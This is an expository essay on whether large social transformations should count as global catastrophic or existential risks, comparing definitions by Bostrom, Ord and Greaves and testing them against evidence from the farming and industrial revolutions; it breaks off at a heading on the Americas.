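# Whether large social change should be classed as a catastrophic or existential risk

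## What catastrophic and existential risk mean

A large social change, or transformation, is a lasting change, good or bad, in how most people live, work, govern themselves or think. The usual example is the Industrial Revolution, which replaced much human and animal labour with machines and drew millions of people from villages into cities. Writers on the long-run future of humanity use "global catastrophic risk" for a risk of serious harm to people across the world, and "existential risk" for a risk to humanity's entire future. Some writers apply these terms to any sufficiently large transformation, while others apply them only to particular losses that a transformation might bring.

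### Global catastrophic risk

In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, who edited it, used the term loosely for a risk that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They gave examples instead of a cut-off. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not count. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, even if some region of the world escaped it. They left everything in between vague. In his review of the book, Baum (2009) gave the upper example as if it were the threshold, which would exclude an event that killed two million people, a case Bostrom and Ćirković left undecided.

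*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Global Priorities Project, uses a much higher threshold. The Project's definition, as quoted by Gizmodo, covers events or processes that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact". A tenth of the population in 2016 was some 740 million people, more than seventy times the 2008 threshold. The choice of threshold changes which past disasters qualify. A HuffPost article published on the day of the report's release put the deaths from the Spanish flu of 1918 at up to one person in twenty, and those from the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian at nearer one in six each. By these estimates, the two older plagues meet both thresholds and the Spanish flu meets only the 2008 one, though the article still lists it among global catastrophes.

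For a transformation, the words "comparable impact" matter more than the death toll, because a transformation can alter nearly everyone's life without killing many people. Some definitions don't specify a death toll. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* states that no precise definition is universally accepted, and includes threats to "the basic foundations of human societies" alongside threats to life and subsistence. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has used the term for risks that could turn humanity's very long-term trajectory "in a less favorable direction", including, at the mild end, a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards.

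The Foundation's wording comes closest of these to classing a change by its size. Read literally, it would cover a movement that replaced hereditary monarchy with elected government everywhere, because that would threaten the foundations of monarchical societies. Few people would call that a catastrophe, and the Foundation presumably does not mean to include it. "Threatens" already implies that the foundations deserve to stand, or that nothing as good would replace them. Open Philanthropy makes the same assumption explicit with "less favorable".

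### Existential risk

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as a threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that it will survive but suffer a "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Most later work on existential risk starts from this definition.

Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person, through a region and the whole globe, to almost all future generations. Severity is imperceptible, endurable or crushing, where a crushing harm kills people or permanently and drastically lowers their quality of life. A risk is existential if it would do crushing harm to all or nearly all future generations. The Industrial Revolution has had enormous scope, since it shaped the lives of most people born after it. But severity measures harm rather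 than the amount of change, so a transformation of any size is not an existential risk unless it would also do crushing harm.

The weight given to future generations comes from an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could carry on a history that has hardly begun. Most people think the opposite. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there is room for at least 10^16 future lives. On this view, an existential catastrophe is bad mainly because it destroys that future, and the upheaval at the time is a small part of the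 loss.

Bostrom also considers a much deeper transformation than industrialisation, in which humanity evolves, or alters itself with technology, until its members no longer belong to the species *Homo sapiens*. He writes that this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and might be very desirable, depending on what humanity became. Permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

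Bostrom's account depends on a particular view of what humanity should become. Besides extinction, he lists three classes of existential risk: permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He defines all three in terms of "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, calls his definitions techno-utopian and describes the later versions based on expected value as very similar. A reader who does not share the technological ideal can accept the form of the definition (a permanent and drastic loss of something valuable) and still disagree with Bostrom about which futures fit it.

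In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He deliberately left the threshold vague, but added that any existential catastrophe removes the greater part of the potential and leaves very little. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes adding "the vast majority" of the potential to the definition and calling smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes". These smaller losses can still be very large in absolute terms. If the future holds 10^16 lives of equal worth, permanently losing a fifth of them means losing 2 × 10^15 lives, which is still not an existential catastrophe on Ord's wording.

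*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) shows that, under the 2008 definition, neither the group of existential catastrophes nor the group of global catastrophes contains the other. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people but left humanity able to recover fully would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Conversely, Ord describes "desired dystopias", such as a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion or one that forever fails to notice some grave injustice. Such a world could arise without a surge of deaths or economic damage, and its people might be content. Neither popular approval nor turmoil therefore determines whether a transformation is an existential catastrophe.

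*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to what these schemes leave out. It correctly states that Bostrom's original typology counts a risk as existential only if it is both global and terminal, which excludes genocide by definition because genocide strikes one people. This is a reason to ask who bears any given loss, since the total destruction of a people and its way of life can leave the prospects of humanity as a whole much as they were. Classifying such an event as not existential does not measure how bad it was for its victims.

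### From potential to expected value

Bostrom and Ord both rely on the word "potential", but neither defines it precisely. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines three ways to define it and rejects two.

If potential means the value of the best future that remains possible, almost no event reduces it, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. More seriously, a world dictatorship with a one-in-a-hundred chance of overthrow would not reduce potential under this definition, even though it would make the best future very unlikely.

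Potential might instead mean how well things could be expected to go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many of the feared outcomes are frightening because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. Assuming the best conduct excludes those outcomes before the assessment begins.

She settles on expected value, which is the average value of humanity's possible futures, each weighted by its probability. For example, if there are two possible futures, one worth 200 and one worth nothing, and each has a probability of 50%, the expected value is 100. If some event then cuts the probability of the good future to 15%, the expected value drops to 30. On the first reading, humanity has still kept all its potential, because the good future is still possible.

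Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, on the ground that potential is not all or nothing. Greaves makes the idea precise by saying what the fraction is a fraction of. In simplified notation, let E be the expected value of the future on the evidence available, E_C the expected value if event C were to happen, and E_X the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

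E − E_C > α (E − E_X)

where α is a large fraction below 1. In words, the event removes more than a share α of the value that immediate extinction would remove. With extinction at 0 and α at 0.5, a fall from 100 to 30 qualifies and a fall to 80 does not.

Greaves suggests 90% for α but allows that 50% would also be reasonable. The fall to 30 qualifies at 50% but not at 90%, where the expected value would have to drop below 10. She thinks this looseness is appropriate because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way.

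Extinction appears in the formula because values have no natural zero. If we add 1,000 to every figure, the future falls from 1,100 to 1,030 and extinction has a value of 1,000. The fall is still 70 out of a possible 100, so the verdict stays the same. Without extinction in the formula, the loss would be 70 out of 1,100, or about 6%. The formula therefore has two baselines, which are easy to confuse. The loss is measured from E, the value one could have expected beforehand, and extinction only sets the scale.

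Several features of the test bear on transformations.

E_C concerns what the event would cause, not what it would reveal. If an astronomer discovers an asteroid on course for Earth, everyone has reason to lower their estimate of the future's value, but the discovery itself does not make the future worse. Greaves gets this result by using counterfactual imaging, which moves probability to the worlds that would come about if the event happened. Conditioning, the more familiar operation, would instead treat the event as evidence about which world is the actual one. A symptom of social decline is therefore not a catastrophe unless it also causes the damage.

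Greaves's preferred definition also requires that the loss be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tormented people in this century and then dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. She nonetheless sees a case for excluding such an episode, because the cases that worry people in practice make the whole future worse. The condition will matter for social changes that begin terribly but later lead to something better.

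The definition is hard to apply to past events. Everyone knows that the Industrial Revolution happened, so supposing that it happened changes no one's expectations today, and by today's evidence it could be neither a catastrophe nor the reverse. Greaves replies that one can judge an event by the evidence people had before it occurred. She also considers it reasonable to drop the word "expected" and ask how much value the event in fact destroyed. Oddly, that version would count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe if, by a chain of accidents, it led to a permanent tyranny a century later. The two versions can give different answers about historical events because people at the time could foresee so little.

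Using extinction as the benchmark is open to dispute. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, but she lists views that deny this. Some hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, which makes the absence of future people hard to count as a loss. Others give relieving suffering so much priority over happiness that they consider extinction much less bad, or think that other animals would be better off without humans. People who hold these views can still fear a permanent tyranny, but they need a different benchmark for judging how bad it would be, which Greaves does not specify.

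### Risk, catastrophe and their opposite

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and Convergence Analysis complains that writers often use one term for the other. The difference matters when classifying transformations. Suppose, on the same scale, that a transformation carries a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise leaves the future as valuable as before. The expected value falls from 100 to 90. The transformation is not an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test, but it brings an existential risk that almost anyone would call intolerable. If the chance of extinction is instead 60%, the expected value falls to 40, and with α at 0.5 the onset of the transformation counts as an existential catastrophe even if humanity later survives unharmed.

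A third variant is the hardest to give a single label, because the transformation risks extinction but raises the expected value of the future. Suppose the chance of extinction is still 10%, but the transformation doubles the value of humanity's future if humanity survives. The expected value is then 90% of 200, or 180, which is 80 more than without the transformation.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call events that raise expected value on this scale "existential eucatastrophes". They borrowed "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that brings a large increase in expected value, comparable to or greater than the value humanity's future already had. A rise from 100 to 200 or more would clearly qualify, and a rise from 100 to 180 arguably would. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's leading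 past example is the origin of life. They think the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may also qualify, to the extent that these were not inevitable.

In Greaves's scheme, the Industrial Revolution, which the opening question uses as its measure of size, is also a plausible candidate for the opposite of an existential catastrophe. She gives no calculation for this. The classification rests on the belief that industrialisation was unlikely beforehand and that it greatly improved humanity's prospects. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt the second point, since he expects most of the existential risk of the coming century to come from human activity, above all from powerful new technology. Both sides of that dispute would have to argue about gains and losses, because the amount that industrialisation changed doesn't show whether it improved humanity's prospects.

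### Size of change and size of loss

Seth Baum, the reviewer of the 2008 book, later led a group of fourteen authors who built this separation into a scheme for the whole future. In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues distinguish four kinds of path:

- status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is now into the distant future
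- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do civilisation significant harm
- technological transformation trajectories, in which radical breakthroughs put civilisation on a fundamentally different course
- astronomical trajectories, in which civilisation expands beyond Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos.

A future follows the second kind of path if civilisation is harmed, and the third if civilisation changes course. The same future could fit both descriptions if a breakthrough changed civilisation's course and also did it great damage, but the damage would need to be shown separately.

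Baum, Armstrong and colleagues also find that a status quo trajectory is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially given slow astronomical processes such as the ageing of the Sun. This counts heavily against defining catastrophic or existential risk by the size of a change. If the present state of the world will almost certainly not continue, nearly every long future contains a large transformation, including the best ones, and a label that covers them all cannot help anyone choose between them. Today's world, carried forward unchanged, is also a poor baseline for measuring loss, because a transformation can end the present state of the world without taking away anything people could reasonably have expected from the future.

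A vast loss can also occur with little visible social change. Ord holds that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, an event that merely locked in that state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may do irreparable damage to the child's later life.

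A transformation could still deserve the name of catastrophe, or raise the chance of one as an existential risk factor. To find out, one has to put four questions to it:

1. Does anyone lose something of value, or do things only change? The answer requires a baseline, meaning the state or expectation against which one measures the loss.
2. How much do they lose, and who are they? A tenth of the world's population, the whole of one people and most of the value of humanity's future are different magnitudes, and each matters under a different definition.
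3. Is the loss permanent? Both Bostrom's definition and Greaves's preferred one require permanence. The definitions of global catastrophe by death toll do not.
4. Could people prevent the loss without preventing the change? If they could, the danger lies in a particular hazard, such as a war or a seizure of power, that the transformation happens to carry. If they could not, the case for calling the transformation itself the risk is much stronger, although anyone who would stop it must then reckon with Ord's point that a permanent halt can also be an existential catastrophe.

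## The farming and industrial revolutions

Writers who want a benchmark for large social change usually choose the adoption of farming or the Industrial Revolution. Critics have called each a disaster, and admirers credit each with making modern life possible. Skeletons, wage records and burial registers help show what people lost in the two changes and how long the losses lasted. They also show that later generations removed some of the harm without giving up farming or industry.

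### Health and height among early farmers

Farming began in Mesopotamia about 12,000 years ago, and it spread to or arose separately in much of the inhabited world. To test whether people who could grow and store food were healthier than people who had to find it every day, archaeologists first had to learn to read the signs of childhood illness in adult skeletons. Bands of thin enamel form on the teeth when disease or malnutrition interrupts a child's growth. Porous patches on the skull point to anaemia, infection or a poor diet. Adult height is also evidence, because sick or underfed children tend to grow up short.

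In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of skeletal studies from many regions. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a paper on how adults came to digest milk, work in the 1980s linked the move to farming with shorter adults and more bone disease, and later studies have largely confirmed the link. Exceptions include a few places where height stayed the same or rose slightly for a time.

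At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists excavated about 800 skeletons from a community that turned to intensive maize farming around AD 1150. The physiologist Jared Diamond described the results in a magazine essay, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987). Compared with the hunter-gatherers before them, the farmers had nearly 50% more enamel defects, four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infectious disease. Armelagos, who studied the site, put life expectancy at birth at about 26 years before the change and 19 years after it.

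The life expectancy figures may be misleading because archaeologists estimate them from the ages at death in a cemetery. If a community starts having more babies, and many babies die, the average age at death falls even when each child's chance of survival stays the same. Farmers did have more children, so part of the drop from 26 to 19 may reflect extra births. Lesions are also difficult to interpret. They take time to form, so someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves a skeleton with fewer lesions than someone who survives it for years. Anthropologists call this problem the osteological paradox.

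Height is harder to interpret because it is partly inherited. Older comparisons found that early farmers in western Europe were shorter than earlier hunter-gatherers, by about 8 cm for women and 14 cm for men. But the people who brought farming to Europe were largely migrants of different ancestry. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that the height predicted by people's genes also fell sharply when farming arrived, so inheritance may explain some of the difference.

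*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of prehistoric stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2021) aimed to separate the two influences by comparing the heights of 160 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. These people lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. The researchers estimated actual heights mostly from the long bones. They predicted heights using a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with height in modern Europeans.

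Relative to these predictions, people of the Neolithic (the period of the first farmers) were on average 4.47 cm shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. When the team also adjusted for overall ancestry, the gap narrowed to 3.48 cm and the evidence weakened (P = 0.056). These figures come from a preprint. The journal version, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), used data from 167 people and again concluded that early European farmers had relatively poor health.

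The gap is much smaller than in older comparisons, and only 24 of the 160 people lived before farming. The correction for inheritance is also rough, because the polygenic score accounted for about 4% of the variation in height. Illness may not be the only reason early farmers were smaller. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, found smaller bodies alongside a growing population. It suggests that early farmers' bodies may have put less energy into growth and more into fighting disease and having children.

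The decline eventually reversed. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from central and south-east Europe and found stunted growth after the arrival of farming, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Marciniak and colleagues' preprint also shows a recovery, with people making up 3.95 cm of the 4.47 cm height gap by the Iron Age, although only seven people in the sample date from that period. Farming continued throughout, so it did not have to mean poor health. But the recovery was too slow for any single generation to have noticed it.

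### Population growth and the loss of a way back

The population grew as people's health declined. By Diamond's figures, hunter-gatherers rarely exceed one person per ten square miles, while farmers average about a hundred times that density. One reason is that a planted field feeds far more people than a forest with scattered edible plants. Another is that a farming woman could have a child every two years, whereas nomadic mothers spaced births about four years apart because they had to carry their small children. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* also links settled living to shorter gaps between births and faster population growth.

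So more food did not keep people better fed for long. A band that began planting crops had a surplus until its population grew to match the harvest. By then it was too large to go back to living off wild food.

Farming was an early case of lock-in, a state that is extremely hard to reverse. If farming supports a hundred people where foraging supports one, a society that gives it up must find somewhere else for the other ninety-nine or let them starve. Competition also made it hard for groups to remain foragers. Diamond argues that farming bands outbred their neighbours and then killed them or drove them away, because a hundred malnourished farmers can still defeat one healthy hunter. Foragers survived mainly on land that farmers did not want. Farming could spread in this way even if most people would have been better off without it.

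### Diamond's charge and the replies

Diamond calls the adoption of agriculture "in many ways a catastrophe from which we have never recovered". Besides citing the skeletal evidence, he blames farming for famine, since farmers who rely on one or a few crops risk starvation when a crop fails. Crowded settlements that traded with one another spread epidemics that could not take hold among small, scattered bands. Stored food also let rulers live on what others produced. In Greek tombs at Mycenae from about 1500 BC, royal skeletons are two or three inches taller than those of commoners and have, on average, one cavity or missing tooth instead of six.

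He describes hunting and gathering more favourably than his evidence supports. He cites a group of Kalahari Bushmen who spend only 12 to 19 hours a week obtaining food, but that figure excludes the time spent preparing food and making tools. His figures for their good diet come from a month when food was plentiful. He also writes that nomads kept their children four years apart "by infanticide and other means". The health of adult hunter-gatherers depended partly on keeping their numbers low, and any comparison with farming should include the children they killed.

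The economics site Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* argues that there is no clear evidence that hunter-gatherers suffered less murder, rape or enslavement of women than farmers did. This weakens Diamond's broader claim that farming brought the evils of social life into the world, but it does not rebut the evidence from teeth and bones.

A post at Freethought Blogs, *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people* (2016), objects that Diamond never defines "mistake" or says what a successful species would look like. As its title points out, about seven billion people owed their existence to farming. Diamond judges the change by how well people lived, while the post also considers how many people lived.

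Diamond's own account raises a further difficulty with the word "mistake", which implies that someone could have avoided the result by choosing differently. Any single band could have refused to plant crops, but if Diamond is right about competition, its farming neighbours would sooner or later have taken its land. Nobody could decide for all the bands at once. His explanation of how people became trapped supports the claim that farming harmed them, but also makes it doubtful that anyone could have prevented it.

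### A long loss that made later wealth possible

If early farmers were worse off on average than foragers, whether farming was a catastrophe depends first on whether one judges by average or total welfare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 million foragers with a welfare of 10 each were followed by 500 million farmers with a welfare of 6 each. Average welfare would fall by 40%, while total welfare would rise from 50 million to 3 billion. The change would be a severe loss judged by the average but an enormous gain judged by the total, provided that the farmers' lives were worth living.

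Farming clearly left some people worse off, including the hunter-gatherers whom farmers killed or displaced and the first people to give up a varied diet for one made up mostly of maize. It is harder to say this of a villager born two thousand years later. She would never have existed without farming, so farming cannot have made her life worse than it would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Her anaemia is no less painful for that, but saying that farming caused a "loss" for her generation means comparing it with a different set of people who might have lived instead.

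The answer also depends on the time horizon. Over the first few centuries, farming brought worse health and more people. Over ten thousand years, it also brought cities, writing and science, as well as slavery, serfdom and recurrent famine. Up to the present, the benefits include modern medicine and wealth, which depended on specialists whom farmers could feed. Most of the people who have ever lived were born after farming began and before industry did, so a judgement based only on present conditions leaves out most of those affected.

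Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and nobody living through them could have known that the condition was not permanent. Greaves suggests counting a loss as permanent if, at every later date, the future from that date onwards is still much worse than it would have been. By this test the loss from farming was not permanent, since few people think humanity's prospects would be better today if everyone had kept foraging.

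The answer is less clear when judged by the evidence available at the time. Greaves says that if the almost unbreakable world dictatorship in her example fell, one could describe the episode as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. A well-informed observer in 3000 BC might have described farming in the same way, as a trap that people could escape only through a very unlikely series of inventions.

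The dictatorship is a catastrophe because it ruins a future that people could otherwise have expected to be good. Farming differs because the alternative was foraging indefinitely, with a few million people and no prospect of modern medicine. Even a small chance that farming would lead to something much better could make its expected value higher than that of foraging. By this standard, farming was probably never an existential catastrophe. It still did lasting damage to people's health in many parts of the world, and one could reasonably call it a global catastrophe under the loosest definitions. Later wealth does not cancel that harm, because the people who benefit are not the people who were harmed.

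### British wages from 1770 to 1870

The Industrial Revolution left much better records, and its worst period was far shorter. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels argued that factory owners were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Economic historians test this claim with real wages, which are money wages adjusted for the prices of what workers buy. Much of the debate concerns Charles Feinstein's index of British real wages.

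Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared Feinstein's index with estimates of output per worker by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period after Engels, whose book appeared just as it was ending. His growth rates for shorter periods show that wages stood still from 1800 to 1830:

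| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen explains the pause with a model of economic growth. New machines made investment more profitable, so the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the mid-nineteenth. Over the same period, capital owners' share of national income rose from 20% to over 40%, and labour's share fell from about 60% to around half. In the model, savings come out of income from property, so higher profits paid for more mills, machines and railways. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with the new technology. Wages then rose in line with output, and by 1900 labour's share had returned to its old level.

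If the model is right, stagnant wages were part of how Britain industrialised. A government that had taxed profits heavily to help workers in 1810 might have slowed the investment that raised wages after 1840. Other historians attribute much of the hardship to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and kept food expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. On their account, these causes had little to do with machines, and cheaper food could have relieved the hardship without holding back industry.

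Feinstein's figures are also disputed. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued that real wages grew faster than Feinstein thought and that output grew more slowly, so workers would have gained the most. In a working paper, *Pessimism Preserved*, Allen compared the price data behind the two series and built a new index from the better parts of each. The result was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen has a stake in the dispute, so his paper does not settle it.

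A more recent revision is *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022). Crafts, who had co-produced the output estimates that Allen used, agreed that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages, but found that labour's share of national income changed little. Both findings can be true because workers do not mainly buy what they produce. Suppose a mill worker earns ten shillings a week and the price of cloth falls from one shilling a yard to sixpence. Her wage is now worth twenty yards of cloth to her employer instead of ten, but if the price of bread stays the same, she can buy no more bread than before.

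On this account, capitalists did not take a growing share of income at labour's expense. Modest productivity growth limited what anyone could gain. In the working-paper version, Crafts adds that economists looking for a historical case of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share "must look elsewhere". Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes 1770 to 1840 as a period of flat average real wages and growing wage inequality. Crafts and Allen therefore agree that real wages barely rose for decades, but they disagree about why.

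Whether this was a loss depends on the baseline. The average worker gained a little compared with 1770, but received much less than if wages had kept pace with output. The average can also hide severe losses, because when it stays flat while inequality grows, some people's earnings must be falling. Handloom weavers, who could not compete with power looms, are the best-known example.

Industrialisation looks better when compared with what would have happened to Britain without it. According to an article in UnHerd, such rapid population growth would in any previous age have led to a catastrophic fall in living standards, and living standards did fall in most of continental Europe as the population boomed. This argument assumes that Britain's population would have grown as fast without industry. Malthus and Ricardo, writing at the time, thought that higher incomes led to faster population growth.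 To the extent that they were right, industrialisation caused some of the population growth whose effect on living standards it then offset.

### Life expectancy in the industrial towns

Wages measure only part of a standard of living, and a worker who earned slightly more in Manchester might die younger there. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in British towns of more than 100,000 people averaged only 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. The many deaths in early childhood pulled this average below the age at which adults usually died.

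Davenport (2020) argues in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* that the evidence for a crisis in the new industrial towns is thin. For the 1830s, Szreter and Mooney relied on burial records from Glasgow alone, and for the 1840s on figures for Liverpool and Manchester. Davenport agrees that more young children died from about 1830, especially those aged one to four. But she finds the same increase in other countries and in rural areas, where urban smoke and overcrowding cannot easily explain it. The increase lasted until about 1870, and its timing matches the rise and fall of a more dangerous form of scarlet fever. Szreter and Mooney contested her conclusions, which Davenport defended in a reply, *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*.

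Large towns had been even deadlier before industrialisation. In London, life expectancy in the early and mid-eighteenth century was 18 to 22 years by one estimate. In the middle of that century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies born there died before their first birthday. By 1850, infant mortality in Liverpool and Manchester was no higher than it had been in small market towns a hundred years earlier. National life expectancy rose between about 1760 and 1820, then hardly changed until the 1870s, when it began a rise that has continued to the present.

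National life expectancy may have stagnated for half a century partly because people moved to less healthy places. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that life expectancy is 42 years in the countryside and 30 in towns, and that 30% of people live in towns. The national average is 38.4. If life expectancy then rises to 43 in the countryside and 34 in towns, but half the population now lives in towns, the average is 38.5. The average has barely changed even though life expectancy has risen in both places. A family that left its village for a town during those years would still have moved somewhere with a lower life expectancy.

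The revised evidence does not support the idea that industrialisation shortened lives across Britain as a whole. But town dwellers died younger than country people throughout the period, and many of those who died were small children. The gap closed only in the 1930s, after which town dwellers lived longer.

### Industrialisation as a possible existential eucatastrophe

On a longer view, the gains since 1840 far exceed the hardship of the early decades. Greaves counts industrialisation as a plausible eucatastrophe because it may have passed a "great filter", a step that was unlikely beforehand but necessary for intelligent life to develop. Industrialisation does not quite fit that description, since intelligent people existed long before the steam engine. The claim makes more sense if the filter lies between a farming world and a technologically advanced civilisation.

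A numerical example shows how much the odds beforehand matter. Greaves gives an abstract model in which some development would make the future far more valuable than it would otherwise be. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a future with industry 100 and a future without it 10. If industrialisation had a 5% chance of happening, the expected value beforehand was 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5. When it happened, the value rose to 100, a gain of almost six times the earlier expected value, which clearly makes it a eucatastrophe.

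If industrialisation instead had a 95% chance of happening, the expected value was already 95.5, and its arrival added only 4.5. Anything that prevented industrialisation would have mattered more, because it would have cut the expected value from 95.5 to 10, a loss of almost 90%. The same change, producing the same wealth, can therefore be a eucatastrophe or close to a non-event, depending on how probable it was beforehand.

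Historians have not agreed on a figure for that probability. Allen (2021) gives some support to a low figure by tracing the British inventions to local conditions. Real wages in Britain had been rising since about 1620, which gave employers a reason to develop machines that saved labour. Wages were lower in most of Europe and Asia, so the incentive was weaker. But even if an industrial revolution was unlikely in any given century or country, it could still have been likely to happen somewhere within a few thousand years. Greaves's label applies only if it was also unlikely in this broader sense, or at least far from certain.

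The same model can include the dangers of industry. In the 5% example, suppose that industrial technology halves the chance that humanity survives to enjoy the good future, so that an industrial future is worth 50 instead of 100. The expected value before industrialisation is then 12, and industrialisation still more than quadruples it, to 50. This result assumes that a future without industry would be worth only 10. Someone who thinks that a world of farmers could have lasted a very long time in reasonable comfort would put that number much higher, and might conclude that industrialisation made things worse.

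### The hazards of industrialisation

An overall judgement of industrialisation does not show how much of the harm that came with it was avoidable. Child labour, urban disease, mechanised war and carbon emissions all accompanied industrialisation, but people have been much more successful at separating some of these from industry than others.

Child labour is the clearest case of a hazard that people reduced while industrialisation continued. Children had always worked on farms and in family workshops, but mills and mines put them to work for long hours in dangerous places. Parliament's first laws had little effect because enforcement was weak. The Factory Act of 1833 banned the employment of children under nine in most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and appointed inspectors. In 1842 Parliament banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground in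 mines, and by 1880 school attendance was compulsory for young children.

By Allen's figures, output per worker grew faster between 1830 and 1860 than in the previous thirty years, although many mill owners had warned that laws restricting child labour would ruin them. Economic historians dispute how much these laws reduced child labour, since new machinery also lowered the demand for small children and rising wages made parents less dependent on their children's earnings. Either way, Britain continued to industrialise with far fewer children in its mills. Most child labourers worldwide today work in agriculture.

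Urban disease was harder to separate from industrialisation, because factories drew people into crowded towns where infections spread easily. But British towns grew very quickly between 1780 and 1820 without a rise in death rates, and smallpox vaccination saved many lives from about 1800. According to Davenport, Szreter blames the high death rates of the following decades largely on politics, because ratepayers in fast-growing towns did not want to pay for infrastructure and local authorities failed to provide it.

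If Szreter is right, the deaths were preventable at a known cost. Parliament passed major public health laws in 1848 and 1875, and towns spent heavily on sewers and clean water. Historians still disagree about how much of the later fall in mortality came from sanitation and how much from better food. Szreter draws a more pessimistic lesson, that rapid economic growth always brings disruption and deprivation that can damage health. The British record suggests that governments can limit that damage, but in this case they took decades, and children died in the meantime.

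Mechanised war is much more closely tied to industry than colonial conquest and mass killing, which are far older than the steam engine. Industry made it possible to equip, feed and transport armies of millions. The First World War killed around ten million soldiers, and the Second killed more than 60 million people, most of them civilians. Both wars pass the ten million deaths given in 2008 as an example of a global catastrophe, although neither killed a tenth of the world's population.

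The same factories and skills serve both peaceful and military purposes. The chemical process that makes ammonia for fertiliser, which helps feed billions of people, also supplied Germany with explosives during the First World War. A country that keeps its chemical and steel industries also keeps the ability to make weapons. It can choose not to use that ability, and many industrial countries have lived at peace with one another for decades. Treaties and alliances reduce the chance of war, but the capacity to fight one remains, and since 1945 it has included nuclear weapons. Competition puts any state that disarms alone at a disadvantage, much as it once did any band that refused to farm.

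Industry is less closely tied to carbon emissions than it once was. Water powered many early mills, but Britain could hardly have industrialised on the scale it did without coal, and nobody in 1800 had an adequate substitute. For more than a century, preventing the emissions would have meant preventing much of industrialisation. This is no longer true. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, and its emissions have fallen by about half since 1990 while its economy has grown. The world still burns fossil fuels at close to record rates, though.

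The effects of carbon dioxide also last longer than those of the other hazards. When Parliament kept young children out of the mines, the next generation was safe from that work. Burning fossil fuels has raised the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since before industrialisation, and a substantial part of the added gas will stay there for centuries after emissions stop.

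## The conquest and depopulation of the Americas

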